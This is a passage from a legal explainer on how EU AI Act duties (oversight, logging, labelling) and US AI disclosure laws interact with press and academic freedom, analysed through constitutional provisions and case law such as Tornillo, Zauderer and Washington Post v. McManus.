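# Can AI safety rules bind professors, journalists and publishers? Academic freedom, press freedom and the limits of regulation

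## The duties and the freedoms

AI safety obligations are legal duties meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. The largest set is in the European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of these duties fall on companies and government offices, but some also apply to newspapers, publishers and universities. Constitutions and human rights treaties protect their publishing, teaching and research from state interference. How far a safety duty can bind these institutions depends on the wording of the duty and the freedom, and on the test a court uses when the two conflict.

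In a hypothetical case, a newspaper and a university department in the same EU city pay for the same commercial language model, a system that produces text in reply to written instructions (prompts). The newspaper uses it to draft reports on council meetings, and the department uses it to rank applications for a master's programme. A regulator asks both for labels on whatever the model wrote, logs of its use, and proof that a human reviewed the output. The example assumes that every part of the AI Act already applies.

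The two letters deserve different answers, which depend on whether the rule applies by its own terms, whether a constitutional freedom covers the activity and, if so, whether the interference passes the court's test. These questions should be taken in that order because a newspaper doesn't need a constitutional argument if the rule doesn't apply to it, and courts generally prefer reading a law narrowly to striking it down.

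### Does the rule apply?

The regulator's letter happens to cover the three kinds of duty that recur in AI legislation: human oversight, documentation and transparency.

Article 26(2) of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires anyone who uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do the job, and to support them. A high-risk system is one that the Act puts under its strictest duties short of a ban, because of the area in which people use it. The list includes ranking university applicants but not drafting news. Article 26(3) leaves users free to organise the work as they like, but somebody has to be able to show that the oversight happened, so the duty tends to bring paperwork with it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*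 that an organisational chart is not enough. It calls for a named reviewer, a clear power to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Article 26(6) requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the user's control, so a department that uses the model through a vendor's website may have little to keep. Article 26(12) also requires users to cooperate with the authorities, in most cases the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act and can demand documents and inspect premises.

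Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires a label on certain AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a human reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026 and doesn't ban newsrooms from using AI, as the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) points out. Fines for breaking the Article 50 transparency duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. For high-risk systems, Article 26(11) also requires the department to tell applicants that an AI system is helping to decide about them.

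Duties under the rules depend on a party's role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, for money or for free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The newspaper and the department's university are both deployers.

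The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) clarify how the Act applies in less obvious cases, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A media outlet whose editors use AI for news text is a deployer. Its employed journalists are not separate deployers, and by the same reasoning neither are employed professors. The outlet remains responsible if it hires freelancers to run the system for it, but a freelancer who works on her own account is a deployer. A deployer outside the Union falls under the labelling duty if it foresees that people in the Union will see and use the output, so the duty can apply to an American publisher with European readers.

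An organisation can also hold more than one role. If it builds a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name, it becomes a provider, even if nobody outside ever uses the chatbot. The same is true if it retrains an existing system on new data and puts the result into service under its own name. Universities often do this kind of work, and a department that bought a finished product may take on a provider's duties once a postdoc retrains it and the department runs it under the university's name.

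To return to the two letters, the newspaper needs either a label or proof of review, but not both, because the review exempts it from labelling. It doesn't have to keep logs under Article 26, because its use isn't high-risk, though it will want some record of the review in case anyone asks. The department must oversee the system, keep whatever logs it controls, and notify the applicants. It doesn't have to label a ranking that nobody publishes. Being a place of research doesn't exempt it from these duties, because Recital 25 of the Act limits the research exemption for working systems to those built solely for scientific research and development.

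### Does the freedom cover the activity?

If the rule does apply, the newspaper and the department can look for a freedom that covers what they do. The texts that set out these freedoms differ a good deal in whom they name.

The First Amendment to the American Constitution provides that Congress "shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. Courts also apply it to state governments and public bodies. It names the press but not universities, so any academic freedom that American law protects comes from judges' interpretation of the speech clause.

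Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a body separate from the EU. It protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information without interference by public authority. Its second paragraph allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim, such as public safety or the rights of others. The article does not mention universities either, but the European Court of Human Rights treats academic freedom as part of free expression.

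The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both press freedom and academic freedom. Article 11 protects expression and information and requires respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media. Article 13 provides that the arts and scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom "shall be respected". The drafters' explanation, reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' page *Article 13*, derives this right mainly from freedom of thought and expression and allows the same limits as Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But in *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court of Justice held that Article 13 reaches beyond freedom of expression and that courts can enforce its sentence on academic freedom. This was the only judgment on the article as of October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional scholarship.

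Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law protects press freedom and academic freedom differently. Article 5(1), in the English of FRA's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, guarantees freedom of the press and rules out censorship. Article 5(2) lets "general laws" limit those rights, meaning laws that apply to everyone in a situation and don't single out the press. Article 5(3) declares research and teaching free and has no such clause, adding only that freedom of teaching releases nobody from allegiance to the constitution. On paper, then, German professors have stronger protection than German editors.

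Sweden, by contrast, protects the media more strongly than research. Two of its four fundamental laws deal only with media. *The Freedom of the Press Act* (1949) covers print, and the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression covers broadcasting, film and similar media. Public bodies may not scrutinise written matter before printing or prohibit its printing. They also may not inquire into the identity of an author or source, apart from a narrow exception for lawful prosecutions. Under the principle of exclusivity, the state may act against abuses of these freedoms only in the ways the two laws lay down. As the Riksdag's *The Constitution of Sweden* (2023) explains, parliament cannot add a new limit by ordinary statute. It has to amend the fundamental law, which takes two identical votes with a general election in between. One sentence in another fundamental law protects the freedom of research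 "according to rules laid down in law", so ordinary statute determines how strong that protection is.

All of these texts bind the state, and most bind hardly anyone else. The Charter is narrower still, because under its Article 51, which ACA-Europe's *Discussion papers* quote, it applies to EU institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. Enforcing the AI Act is implementing EU law, so the Charter clearly applies to the regulator's letter.

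If a private American publisher orders its reporters to log every prompt, they have no First Amendment claim against the publisher, though their contracts or union may protect them. Likewise, a professor at a private American university has no First Amendment claim against her dean over such an order. The university itself, however, can invoke the First Amendment against a government that tries to dictate its teaching. If a statute requires the employer's order, a constitutional challenge would target the statute.

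Swedish law shows that a constitution can govern what happens inside a private firm. The ban on reprisals in the Freedom of the Press Act binds only public bodies, but the Act also gives each periodical's responsible editor the power to decide its contents, and nothing may appear against the editor's will. Any restriction of that power is void, so the owner can't limit it by contract. Staff who help produce the periodical must keep its sources' identities secret, and can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year if they don't.

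### Does the interference pass the test?

American courts begin by sorting the law into a category, and the category does much of the work.

| Level of review | Government's interest | Fit between the rule and the interest | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelling | The least restrictive means | A law that targets speech for its subject or viewpoint |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Important or substantial | No substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | A law aimed at something else that burdens speech along the way |
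| Rational basis | Legitimate | A reasonable connection | An ordinary business regulation |

Under the two stricter levels, the government has to justify its law. Under rational basis, the challenger has to show that no reasonable justification exists, and challengers rarely succeed. For example, a law might require AI logs to be kept for six months. If it binds every employer that uses AI in hiring, a newspaper's personnel office will probably have to comply, and a court would require little more than a sensible reason for the law. If the same duty binds only outlets that publish on elections, the government will have to prove that no milder rule would work. This is why American litigants spend so much effort arguing over which level applies, and why duties to disclose facts, which courts sometimes treat more leniently, are so contentious.

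European courts mostly use a single test, proportionality, and vary how strictly they apply it. Article 52(1) of the Charter (European Union, 2012) also requires that any limit on a right have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right, a core that no public interest can override. The proportionality test has four steps. The measure must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well. Finally, the burden on the right must not be excessive compared with what the measure achieves.

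Suppose that, to combat disinformation, a law required every newsroom to send its regulator a weekly copy of all prompts its journalists typed into a language model. The aim is legitimate, and the measure is slightly suitable, since the prompts would help to trace how a false story came about. The third step, necessity, is harder to pass, because the newsroom could keep the prompts itself and hand over specific ones when a court orders it. The government might answer that this milder measure would work less well, since newsrooms would delete embarrassing prompts. That's a fair reply, and the law may pass the third step because of it. But the reply doesn't help at the fourth step, where the harm is weighed against the gain. Journalists paste interview notes containing the names of sources into these systems, and a weekly delivery of those names to the state would frighten off the people on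 whom reporting depends, in return for a slightly quicker inquiry into the occasional false story.

Sweden's print law leaves much less room for such weighing. A court would ask whether the Freedom of the Press Act permits the measure, and a standing order to hand over prompts that identify sources looks very much like the inquiry that the Act forbids. An EU regulation complicates this, because it applies in Sweden without a vote of the Swedish parliament, and the Court of Justice holds that EU law takes precedence even over national constitutions. Mediemyndigheten, Sweden's media authority, has asked for an assessment of which constitutionally protected actors the AI Act covers and how its rules relate to the two media laws. It considers this especially important if the AI Act affects editorial content.

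## When ordinary laws bind the American press

American courts usually hold newspapers to the same laws as other businesses, but apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out the press. They drew this distinction in cases about unions, monopolies and taxes, and would start from those cases if a publisher challenged an AI law.

### General laws

The rule that general laws bind the press goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. National Labor Relations Board* (1937). In October 1935 the Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative with about 1,350 members, dismissed Morris Watson, who rewrote incoming news in its New York office and judged what was worth passing on. AP recorded poor work as the reason. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to unionise, found that AP had really dismissed him for organising for the American Newspaper Guild,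 and ordered it to offer him his job back with lost pay. In court, AP didn't contest that finding but argued that a news service can't stay impartial unless it is completely free to hire and dismiss the people who edit its news.

AP lost by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts noted that AP had never accused Watson of bias or said it expected any. The labour statute barred AP only from dismissing him for union activity, so it could still dismiss him for incompetence, slanted editing or disobeying its editorial policy. Roberts found that the law did not abridge press freedom because AP kept full control of what it published. A newspaper publisher, he wrote, has "no special immunity from the application of general laws". It must answer for libel, obey antitrust law and pay the same taxes as everyone else.

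Justice George Sutherland, for the four dissenters, thought the freedom to choose an editorial policy was worth little without the freedom to choose the people who carry it out. He imagined a labour journal whose editorial writer leaves the union and takes up the employers' cause. A statute that forbade employers to dismiss people for not belonging to a union would force the journal to keep him. Sutherland argued that AP shouldn't have to wait for a slanted story before acting, just as a litigant doesn't have to accept a juror with a small stake in the outcome. The labour journal is a good example, and Roberts had no direct answer to it. He said that courts decide on the facts before them and that AP had presented no such case. A publisher who could prove that a labour order forced a partisan onto its news desk would therefore still have an argument.

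In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, to AP's by-laws. The by-laws barred members from selling news to non-members and let members make it very hard for a local competitor to join. If a member objected, an applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay 10% of everything AP had charged members in the same city and field since 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, this came to more than $1.4 million.

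Justice Hugo Black, writing for a five-to-three majority, saw no reason for the Sherman Act to treat publishers differently from people who sell food or steel. He reasoned that the First Amendment rests on the idea that the public is best off with news from many rival sources, so it could hardly protect a combination that kept news from rivals. Black added in a footnote that the decree didn't make AP print anything its editors wanted to leave out.

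Roberts, who had written the 1937 opinion, dissented this time, and Chief Justice Harlan Stone joined him. He thought the Court was turning AP into a public utility and feared "a first step in the shackling of the press". He pointed out that the labour order had left AP's control over its own news untouched. Justice Frank Murphy agreed that general laws bind the press, but he wanted clear proof, after a full examination of the facts, before the government interfered with the distribution of news. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes the case as a clash between two ideas of a free press, one centred on the rights of dominant newspapers and the other on those of readers and smaller papers. Black's side won, so a general law can govern the news business itself as well as its employment practices,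 at least while editors keep control of the content.

The U.S. Supreme Court went a step further in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991), a dispute over what two newspapers had printed. During Minnesota's 1982 election for governor, Dan Cohen, who was working with the Republican campaign, offered reporters court records about the rival candidate for lieutenant governor, and the reporters promised not to name him. The records showed a charge of unlawful assembly that did not lead to a conviction, and a conviction for leaving a shop without paying for $6 worth of sewing materials, which a court had later set aside. Editors at both papers printed Cohen's name anyway, and his employer fired him the same day. A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation. Minnesota's highest court then held that the First Amendment barred him from recovering under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can hold people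 to a promise even without a contract.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cohen, five to four. Justice Byron White wrote that the doctrine applies to everyone in Minnesota who makes promises, so courts should enforce it against newspapers with no more scrutiny than against anyone else. He called any resulting reluctance among editors to name their sources "incidental, and constitutionally insignificant." The case went back to Minnesota's highest court, which restored the $200,000 award in 1992.

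Justice Harry Blackmun objected that nobody in the labour and antitrust cases had faced liability for what they published, whereas Cohen was suing over the publication itself. He pointed to *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which a unanimous Court limited a public figure's right to damages for emotional distress over a parody, although the law on emotional distress also applies to everyone. Justice David Souter would have weighed the competing interests in each case. He thought knowing Cohen's identity was useful to voters, because the leak could reflect on the candidate he advised. He left room for liability where a newspaper exposes a private person.

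White's best answer was that the newspapers had restricted themselves by making a promise. A general AI law that limits what newspapers may print involves no such promise, so *Cohen* supports it less than the opinion's sweeping language suggests.

### Laws that single out the press

The rule against singling out the press began with a case about Louisiana's 2% tax on the advertising receipts of newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000. Supporters of Senator Huey Long passed the tax after Long and the governor sent legislators a circular calling it "a tax on lying". Thirteen newspapers had to pay it, and 12 of them had opposed Long (Lewis 2022, *Grosjean v. American Press Co*). In 1936 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the tax. Sutherland's opinion, written a year before his dissent in Watson's case, called it "a deliberate and calculated device" to limit the circulation of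 information.

In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to a tax with no sign of a bad motive. Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax but taxed the ink and paper they used beyond the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974, only 11 publishers, who produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed this tax. The Star Tribune paid $608,634 of the $893,355 the state collected.

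Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that a legislature that overtaxes every business will face opposition from all of them, but one that taxes only newspapers will meet little resistance. She added that the threat of a heavier tax can make editors hold back their criticism. Minnesota therefore needed an interest of compelling importance that it couldn't serve without taxing the press differently. Raising revenue didn't qualify, because the state could have taxed newspapers along with everyone else. Eight of the nine justices voted to strike down the tax, though Justice White would have relied only on how few publishers paid it.

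Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, calculated that the ordinary sales tax would have cost the Star Tribune about $3.7 million for 1974 and 1975. The newspaper paid only $1.2 million, so it had apparently benefited from the state's special treatment. O'Connor replied that a legislature with a special tax regime for the press could make it heavier later, and that courts are bad at comparing the burdens of different taxes. But she suggested in a footnote that taxing the press at a lower rate under the ordinary sales tax would be acceptable. By that reasoning, lawmakers who want to limit the burden on newsrooms are safer giving them a lighter duty under a general AI rule than writing them a separate code, even a generous one.

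A law can also be unconstitutional if it gives lighter duties to only some publishers. In *Arkansas Writers' Project, Inc. v. Ragland* (1987), Arkansas exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports journals from its general sales tax. *Arkansas Times*, a general-interest monthly with a circulation of about 28,000, had to pay, along with at most two other magazines. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the magazine by seven votes to two. Writing for the majority, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that so few magazines paid, and objected even more that officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it owed tax. Arkansas said that the exemption helped new publishers get established, but it covered prosperous trade journals and not struggling general-interest magazines.

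Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in *Arkansas Writers' Project, Inc. v. Ragland* because he saw the tax exemption as an ordinary subsidy, and the majority had given no rational basis for distinguishing it from many lawful ones. He had a point, since subsidies always favour somebody. Justice Thurgood Marshall's worry, in the majority opinion, about officials reading magazines is harder to dismiss, and it carries over to AI rules. If a rule applies only to AI-drafted coverage of elections, an official has to read the article to know whether it applies.

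In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), however, the Supreme Court voted seven to two, over Marshall's dissent, to let Arkansas extend its sales tax to cable television while still exempting newspapers. O'Connor found no attempt to target a few speakers or their ideas, because about a hundred cable operators paid the tax regardless of what they showed. She reasoned that a state may tax one medium and exempt another unless the difference threatens to suppress particular ideas.

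*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) concerned a federal law that made cable operators carry local broadcast stations. The operators argued that the law had to satisfy strict scrutiny because it singled them out. O'Connor's opinion in the Minnesota case had treated special burdens on the press as suspect "unless justified by some special characteristic of the press". Writing for a narrow majority, Justice Anthony Kennedy found such a characteristic in cable. An operator controls the wire into the subscriber's home and can cut off a rival station at will. This power explained why Congress regulated cable and not other media, and it had nothing to do with what the operators chose to say. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and in 1997, with more evidence before it, upheld the law by five votes to four.

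The Court relied on the same reasoning in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which concerned a statute that named a single company. It unanimously upheld the law, holding that a foreign adversary's ability to use its control of TikTok to collect data on 170 million American users was a special characteristic that justified different treatment. The argument works best when the characteristic is a fact about the business, such as its wires or its owners, and not about the message.

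### Reading a statute to leave publishers out

A publisher can win without a constitutional ruling if the court finds that the statute doesn't apply. *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) is the standard example. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires people who sell investment advice to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, but excludes publishers of "bona fide" newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation. Christopher Lowe lost his registration after criminal convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money, but kept selling investment newsletters. The SEC sued to stop him, arguing that the exclusion didn't protect people like him.

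Lowe won without a dissenting vote. Justice John Paul Stevens read the exclusion broadly, reasoning that Congress in 1940 knew of the Court's recent press-freedom rulings and wanted to avoid conflict with them. Under his reading, a genuine newsletter that appears regularly and gives all its readers the same advice counts as a publication, whatever its publisher's criminal record. Advice tailored to one client would still require registration. White and two other justices thought the statute plainly covered Lowe, but would have held that applying it to him violated the First Amendment.

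White's objection shows the limits of this method. Stevens could rely on an exclusion for publishers, and three colleagues still thought he had stretched it. If an AI statute has no such exclusion, a judge could still read a vague term like "service" narrowly but couldn't override clear wording. The distinction between general and personal advice could also hurt publishers who use AI. A newspaper that prints a column on pensions is safe under *Lowe*, but a chatbot on its website that tells each reader how to invest her savings looks much more like an adviser.

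### One publisher and three AI laws

Suppose a newspaper in New York uses AI to screen job applicants, sort and search personal data, and draft articles, and a different law covers each use.

The hiring law might resemble New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, which requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools for bias by sex and race. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on Watson governs here, and the company will almost certainly have to comply, even when it hires editors. The audit leaves it free to choose reporters for their judgement, style or politics. An exemption for small employers wouldn't help the company. Federal wage law in the 1940s left out seamen and farmworkers, and the Supreme Court explained in 1983 that such isolated exceptions hadn't stopped the law from binding newspapers. The city also makes employers publish a summary of the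 audit, which raises the separate problem of forced disclosure.

Next, suppose that a state forbids every business to put personal data into an AI system without the person's consent. A newspaper's marketing department has to comply when it uses AI to predict which subscribers will cancel, just as a gym would. The investigations desk is a harder case. Its reporters want to use a model to search 40,000 leaked pages from a property developer for officials who took money, and they cannot realistically ask those officials for consent.

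Read literally, the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Cohen* means that the reporters must obey, since the law covers everybody and its effect on reporting is incidental. The newspaper would cite cases, which White accepted but distinguished, holding that a state can't punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information of public significance unless the state has an interest "of the highest order". In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Court protected a radio host who had broadcast a phone call that somebody else had illegally intercepted, although the wiretapping law applied to everyone. So the state probably can't penalise the finished article. It is less certain whether it can forbid the search that led to the article, because White's list of binding general laws includes several that make newsgathering harder. The newspaper's lawyers would do well to start with the *Lowe*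 argument, that the legislature meant commercial uses of data, not reporting.

The last law requires news organisations, and no one else, to have an editor with state-approved training check every AI-drafted article and sign a log. Like the tax in *Minneapolis Star*, it singles out the press, so strict scrutiny would apply. The state would probably argue that the speed at which machine-written errors spread is a special characteristic in the *Turner* sense. That comparison is weak because a cable operator's control of the wire was a fact about its equipment, whereas the state's worry here is that readers will believe false stories. The law also exempts companies and political campaigns, which publish machine-written text too. A court would probably strike it down.

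Extending the rule to everyone who publishes AI-written text would stop it from singling out the press, but the cases that apply general laws to the press still wouldn't support it. Those cases involved laws on employment, trade and promises, which affected the press only incidentally. A law about publishing burdens speech directly, whoever the publisher is. If it also dictates words to print, it is open to challenge under *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) and the cases on compelled speech.

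### General on paper

Some laws apply to everyone but mostly burden editorial work. For example, a state might require every business to keep for a year all the prompts its staff use to write text for the public. A bakery would have a few prompts for its menu, while a newspaper would have thousands, some of them naming sources.

Courts look past the form of a law. The Arkansas magazine tax was in form a general sales tax, but its exemptions meant that it applied to some magazines and not others. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) is closer to the prompt law. New York tried to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the shop from closure because the law had nothing to do with books. But Chief Justice Warren Burger noted that scrutiny applies when a law about conduct disproportionately burdens people engaged in protected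 speech, and he gave the Minnesota ink tax as an example.

No case sets the point at which a burden on the press becomes disproportionate. Minnesota's tax fell on too few newspapers to survive, 14 out of 388, while Arkansas's tax on about a hundred cable operators was upheld. In both states, though, the legislature had decided who would pay. The prompt law applies to the bakery too, and affects it less only because the bakery writes less. The newspaper would therefore have trouble proving that the state had singled it out. A court would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny, and the main dispute would be whether the state really needs every prompt.

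A general duty of human oversight is also a hard case. Suppose that every business that uses AI must appoint a trained reviewer with the power to stop its output. In a bank this is a staffing rule, but in a newsroom the person who decides whether a draft runs is an editor, so the state would be prescribing an editor's training and powers. Roberts could uphold the order to rehire Watson because AP remained free to dismiss him for editing against its policy. If the publisher could likewise overrule or replace the reviewer, the oversight duty would look much like the labour law upheld in 1937. If the statute shielded the reviewer's decisions from the publisher, Sutherland's argument about choosing the people who carry out a policy would be much stronger than it was in Watson's case.

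## Forced disclosure and New York's bill on AI-written news

A law can burden a publisher by requiring speech as well as by restricting it. American lawyers call the first kind of burden compelled disclosure, a legal duty to state information that the speaker would otherwise leave out. Examples include requiring labels on machine-written news and requiring AI companies to describe their training data. American courts have several tests for such duties.

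### Which test applies

Newspapers have strong protection against being forced to publish. A 1913 Florida statute gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply in its pages, printed as prominently and in the same type as the attack. Refusing was a crime. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, and wouldn't print his replies. Florida's highest court sided with Tornillo because it thought the statute gave the public more information. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974).

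Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned partly that a reply takes up type, paper and space that the editors wanted for something else, so an editor who expects to print one may criticise less. But he said the statute would fail even if the reply cost nothing, because deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job. Burger accepted that a few owners controlled much of the press and that citizens had little chance to answer back. A responsible press was desirable, he wrote, but "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated." Justice William Brennan added that the ruling left open whether a state may let someone who has proved a libel demand a retraction. A state might therefore be able to make a newspaper correct a proven falsehood, but this doesn't support requiring a notice on an accurate story.

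Businesses have less protection when they advertise. "Commercial speech" is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale, and a newspaper's reporting doesn't count just because the newspaper costs money. In the 1970s New York's utility regulator, worried about fuel shortages, banned electricity companies from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Supreme Court struck down the ban by eight votes to one in *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The Court held that if an advertisement concerns something lawful and isn't misleading, the state needs a substantial interest to restrict it, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. The ban did serve a substantial interest in saving energy, but it also blocked advertisements for efficient equipment such as heat pumps. Justice Lewis Powell suggested that the regulator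 could instead make utilities include facts about efficiency and cost, which he evidently considered a milder measure.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) made that idea a separate test. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, which many readers wouldn't have known were separate from legal fees. Justice Byron White's opinion upheld Ohio's reprimand on this point. He reasoned that commercial speech is protected mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has little claim to withhold a fact from them. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

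North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, what percentage of the money they had raised over the previous year had actually reached the charities. The figure was factual and would have been useful to donors, but in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), Brennan, now writing for the majority, applied the strict standard anyway. He reasoned that even if the figure was commercial speech by itself, fundraisers had to state it during an appeal for a cause, and a court couldn't separate the two. He also rejected any difference between forcing someone to state a fact and forcing them to state an opinion. Otherwise, a state could make everyone who speaks in favor of a public project begin with the average cost overrun on similar projects. North Carolina had milder options, such as publishing the figures itself and prosecuting fraud.

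In a footnote in *Riley*, Brennan wrote that a state may still require a fundraiser to disclose that he is a professional. Justice Antonin Scalia refused to join that footnote. A label identifying an article as AI-written is more like that disclosure than like the percentages at issue in *Riley*.

The most recent of the main cases, *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), made it harder for disclosure laws to qualify for the lenient test. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortions. Unlicensed centres had to say that they had no licence. The Court ruled 5–4 against both requirements. Justice Clarence Thomas held that the first didn't qualify for the lenient test because it concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The second failed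 even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown no real harm and a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement next to it, in as many as 13 languages. Thomas said he wasn't questioning the legality of familiar health warnings or required disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the reasoning threatened many ordinary disclosure laws, since most of them prescribe what someone must say.

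| Test | What puts a duty there | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The required words attach to news, opinion or an appeal for a cause | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means |
| *Central Hudson* | The speech is commercial, but the disclosure doesn't qualify for *Zauderer* | A substantial interest, directly advanced, with no more burden than necessary |
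| *Zauderer* | The speech is commercial, and the disclosure is an uncontroversial fact about the speaker's own goods or services | A reasonable link to the state's interest and no undue burden |

Courts can therefore apply different tests to the same required disclosure, depending on where it appears. A state would probably need only a sensible reason to require the words "produced with AI" on an advertisement for stock photographs. If it required them on a charity's letter about famine, *Riley* would apply, and the state's best argument would rest on the footnote in that opinion. If it required them on a newspaper's front page, the state would also have to deal with *Tornillo*.

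Judges also disagree about how far *Zauderer* reaches. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), some courts apply it to nearly any factual statement about a product, and have used it to uphold cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. Other courts treat it as an exception to *Central Hudson*, and a minority of judges would confine it to advertisements that would otherwise mislead. It is also unclear what counts as "uncontroversial". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and nearby states, upheld a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Later rulings went against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried food, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

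### Maryland's law on political advertisements

No court has yet ruled on an AI label for news. The closest case concerned political advertising on newspaper websites. In 2018, after Russian operatives used social media to interfere in the 2016 presidential election, Maryland passed a law on online political ads. It covered any website or app that accepted paid political ads and had at least 100,000 monthly visitors in the United States. That included Facebook and Google, as well as *The Washington Post*, *The Baltimore Sun* and several smaller Maryland papers.

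The law imposed a publication duty and an inspection duty. Within 48 hours of an advertisement's purchase, the site had to post the price and the identities of the buyer and the people who controlled the buyer, and keep this online until a year after the election. The site also had to keep a file for the state elections board and produce it within 48 hours if the board asked. The file held a copy of the advertisement and recorded which candidate or ballot question it concerned, which side it took, when and roughly where it ran, whom it targeted and how often people saw it.

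The newspapers sued, and a federal judge blocked the law as it applied to them. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, agreed in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson's opinion found several familiar First Amendment problems, including that the law singled out speech for its political content and made newspapers publish information they would have left out.

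Wilkinson was also troubled that the law put the duty to disclose on those who ran the advertisements. Campaign-finance laws usually bind candidates and donors, who will put up with paperwork because they want to win. A newspaper has no such stake in any one political advertisement and can avoid the paperwork by rejecting it. Google had already stopped selling political advertisements in Maryland, so the law was reducing the political speech voters saw, though it was meant to inform them.

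Maryland argued for "exacting scrutiny", the standard for campaign-finance disclosure, which requires a substantial relation to an important interest and is easier to meet than strict scrutiny. The court didn't choose between the two because the law failed even exacting scrutiny. Russian operatives had relied mostly on social media and on unpaid posts, which the law didn't cover. Maryland had no evidence that they had bought advertisements on the newspaper sites it wanted to regulate.

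The court also objected that the inspection duty let a state agency examine a newspaper's files with almost no limit on when or why. But the court confined its ruling to the news publishers who had sued and left open whether Maryland could apply the law to Facebook or Google.

*McManus* suggests that even short, factual disclosure rules are not safe from constitutional challenge. The required information was dry, came from the advertiser, and concerned the commercial side of the newspaper, which is normally the easiest part to regulate, but the newspapers still won. However, the advertisements were political speech, and Maryland gave a particularly weak reason for covering newspapers at all. A state with better evidence about newsrooms would have a somewhat stronger case.

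### California's training-data law

The leading AI case, which does not involve the press, may settle how far states can go in requiring disclosure of facts about AI. It concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, when the data were collected, and whether they were bought or licensed. Developers must also say whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022, including free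 ones.

The law has no minimum company size and covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. A university laboratory that retrains an open model and puts it online for Californians would therefore seem to owe the same summary as a large AI company. So would a newspaper that does the same with a chatbot for its readers.

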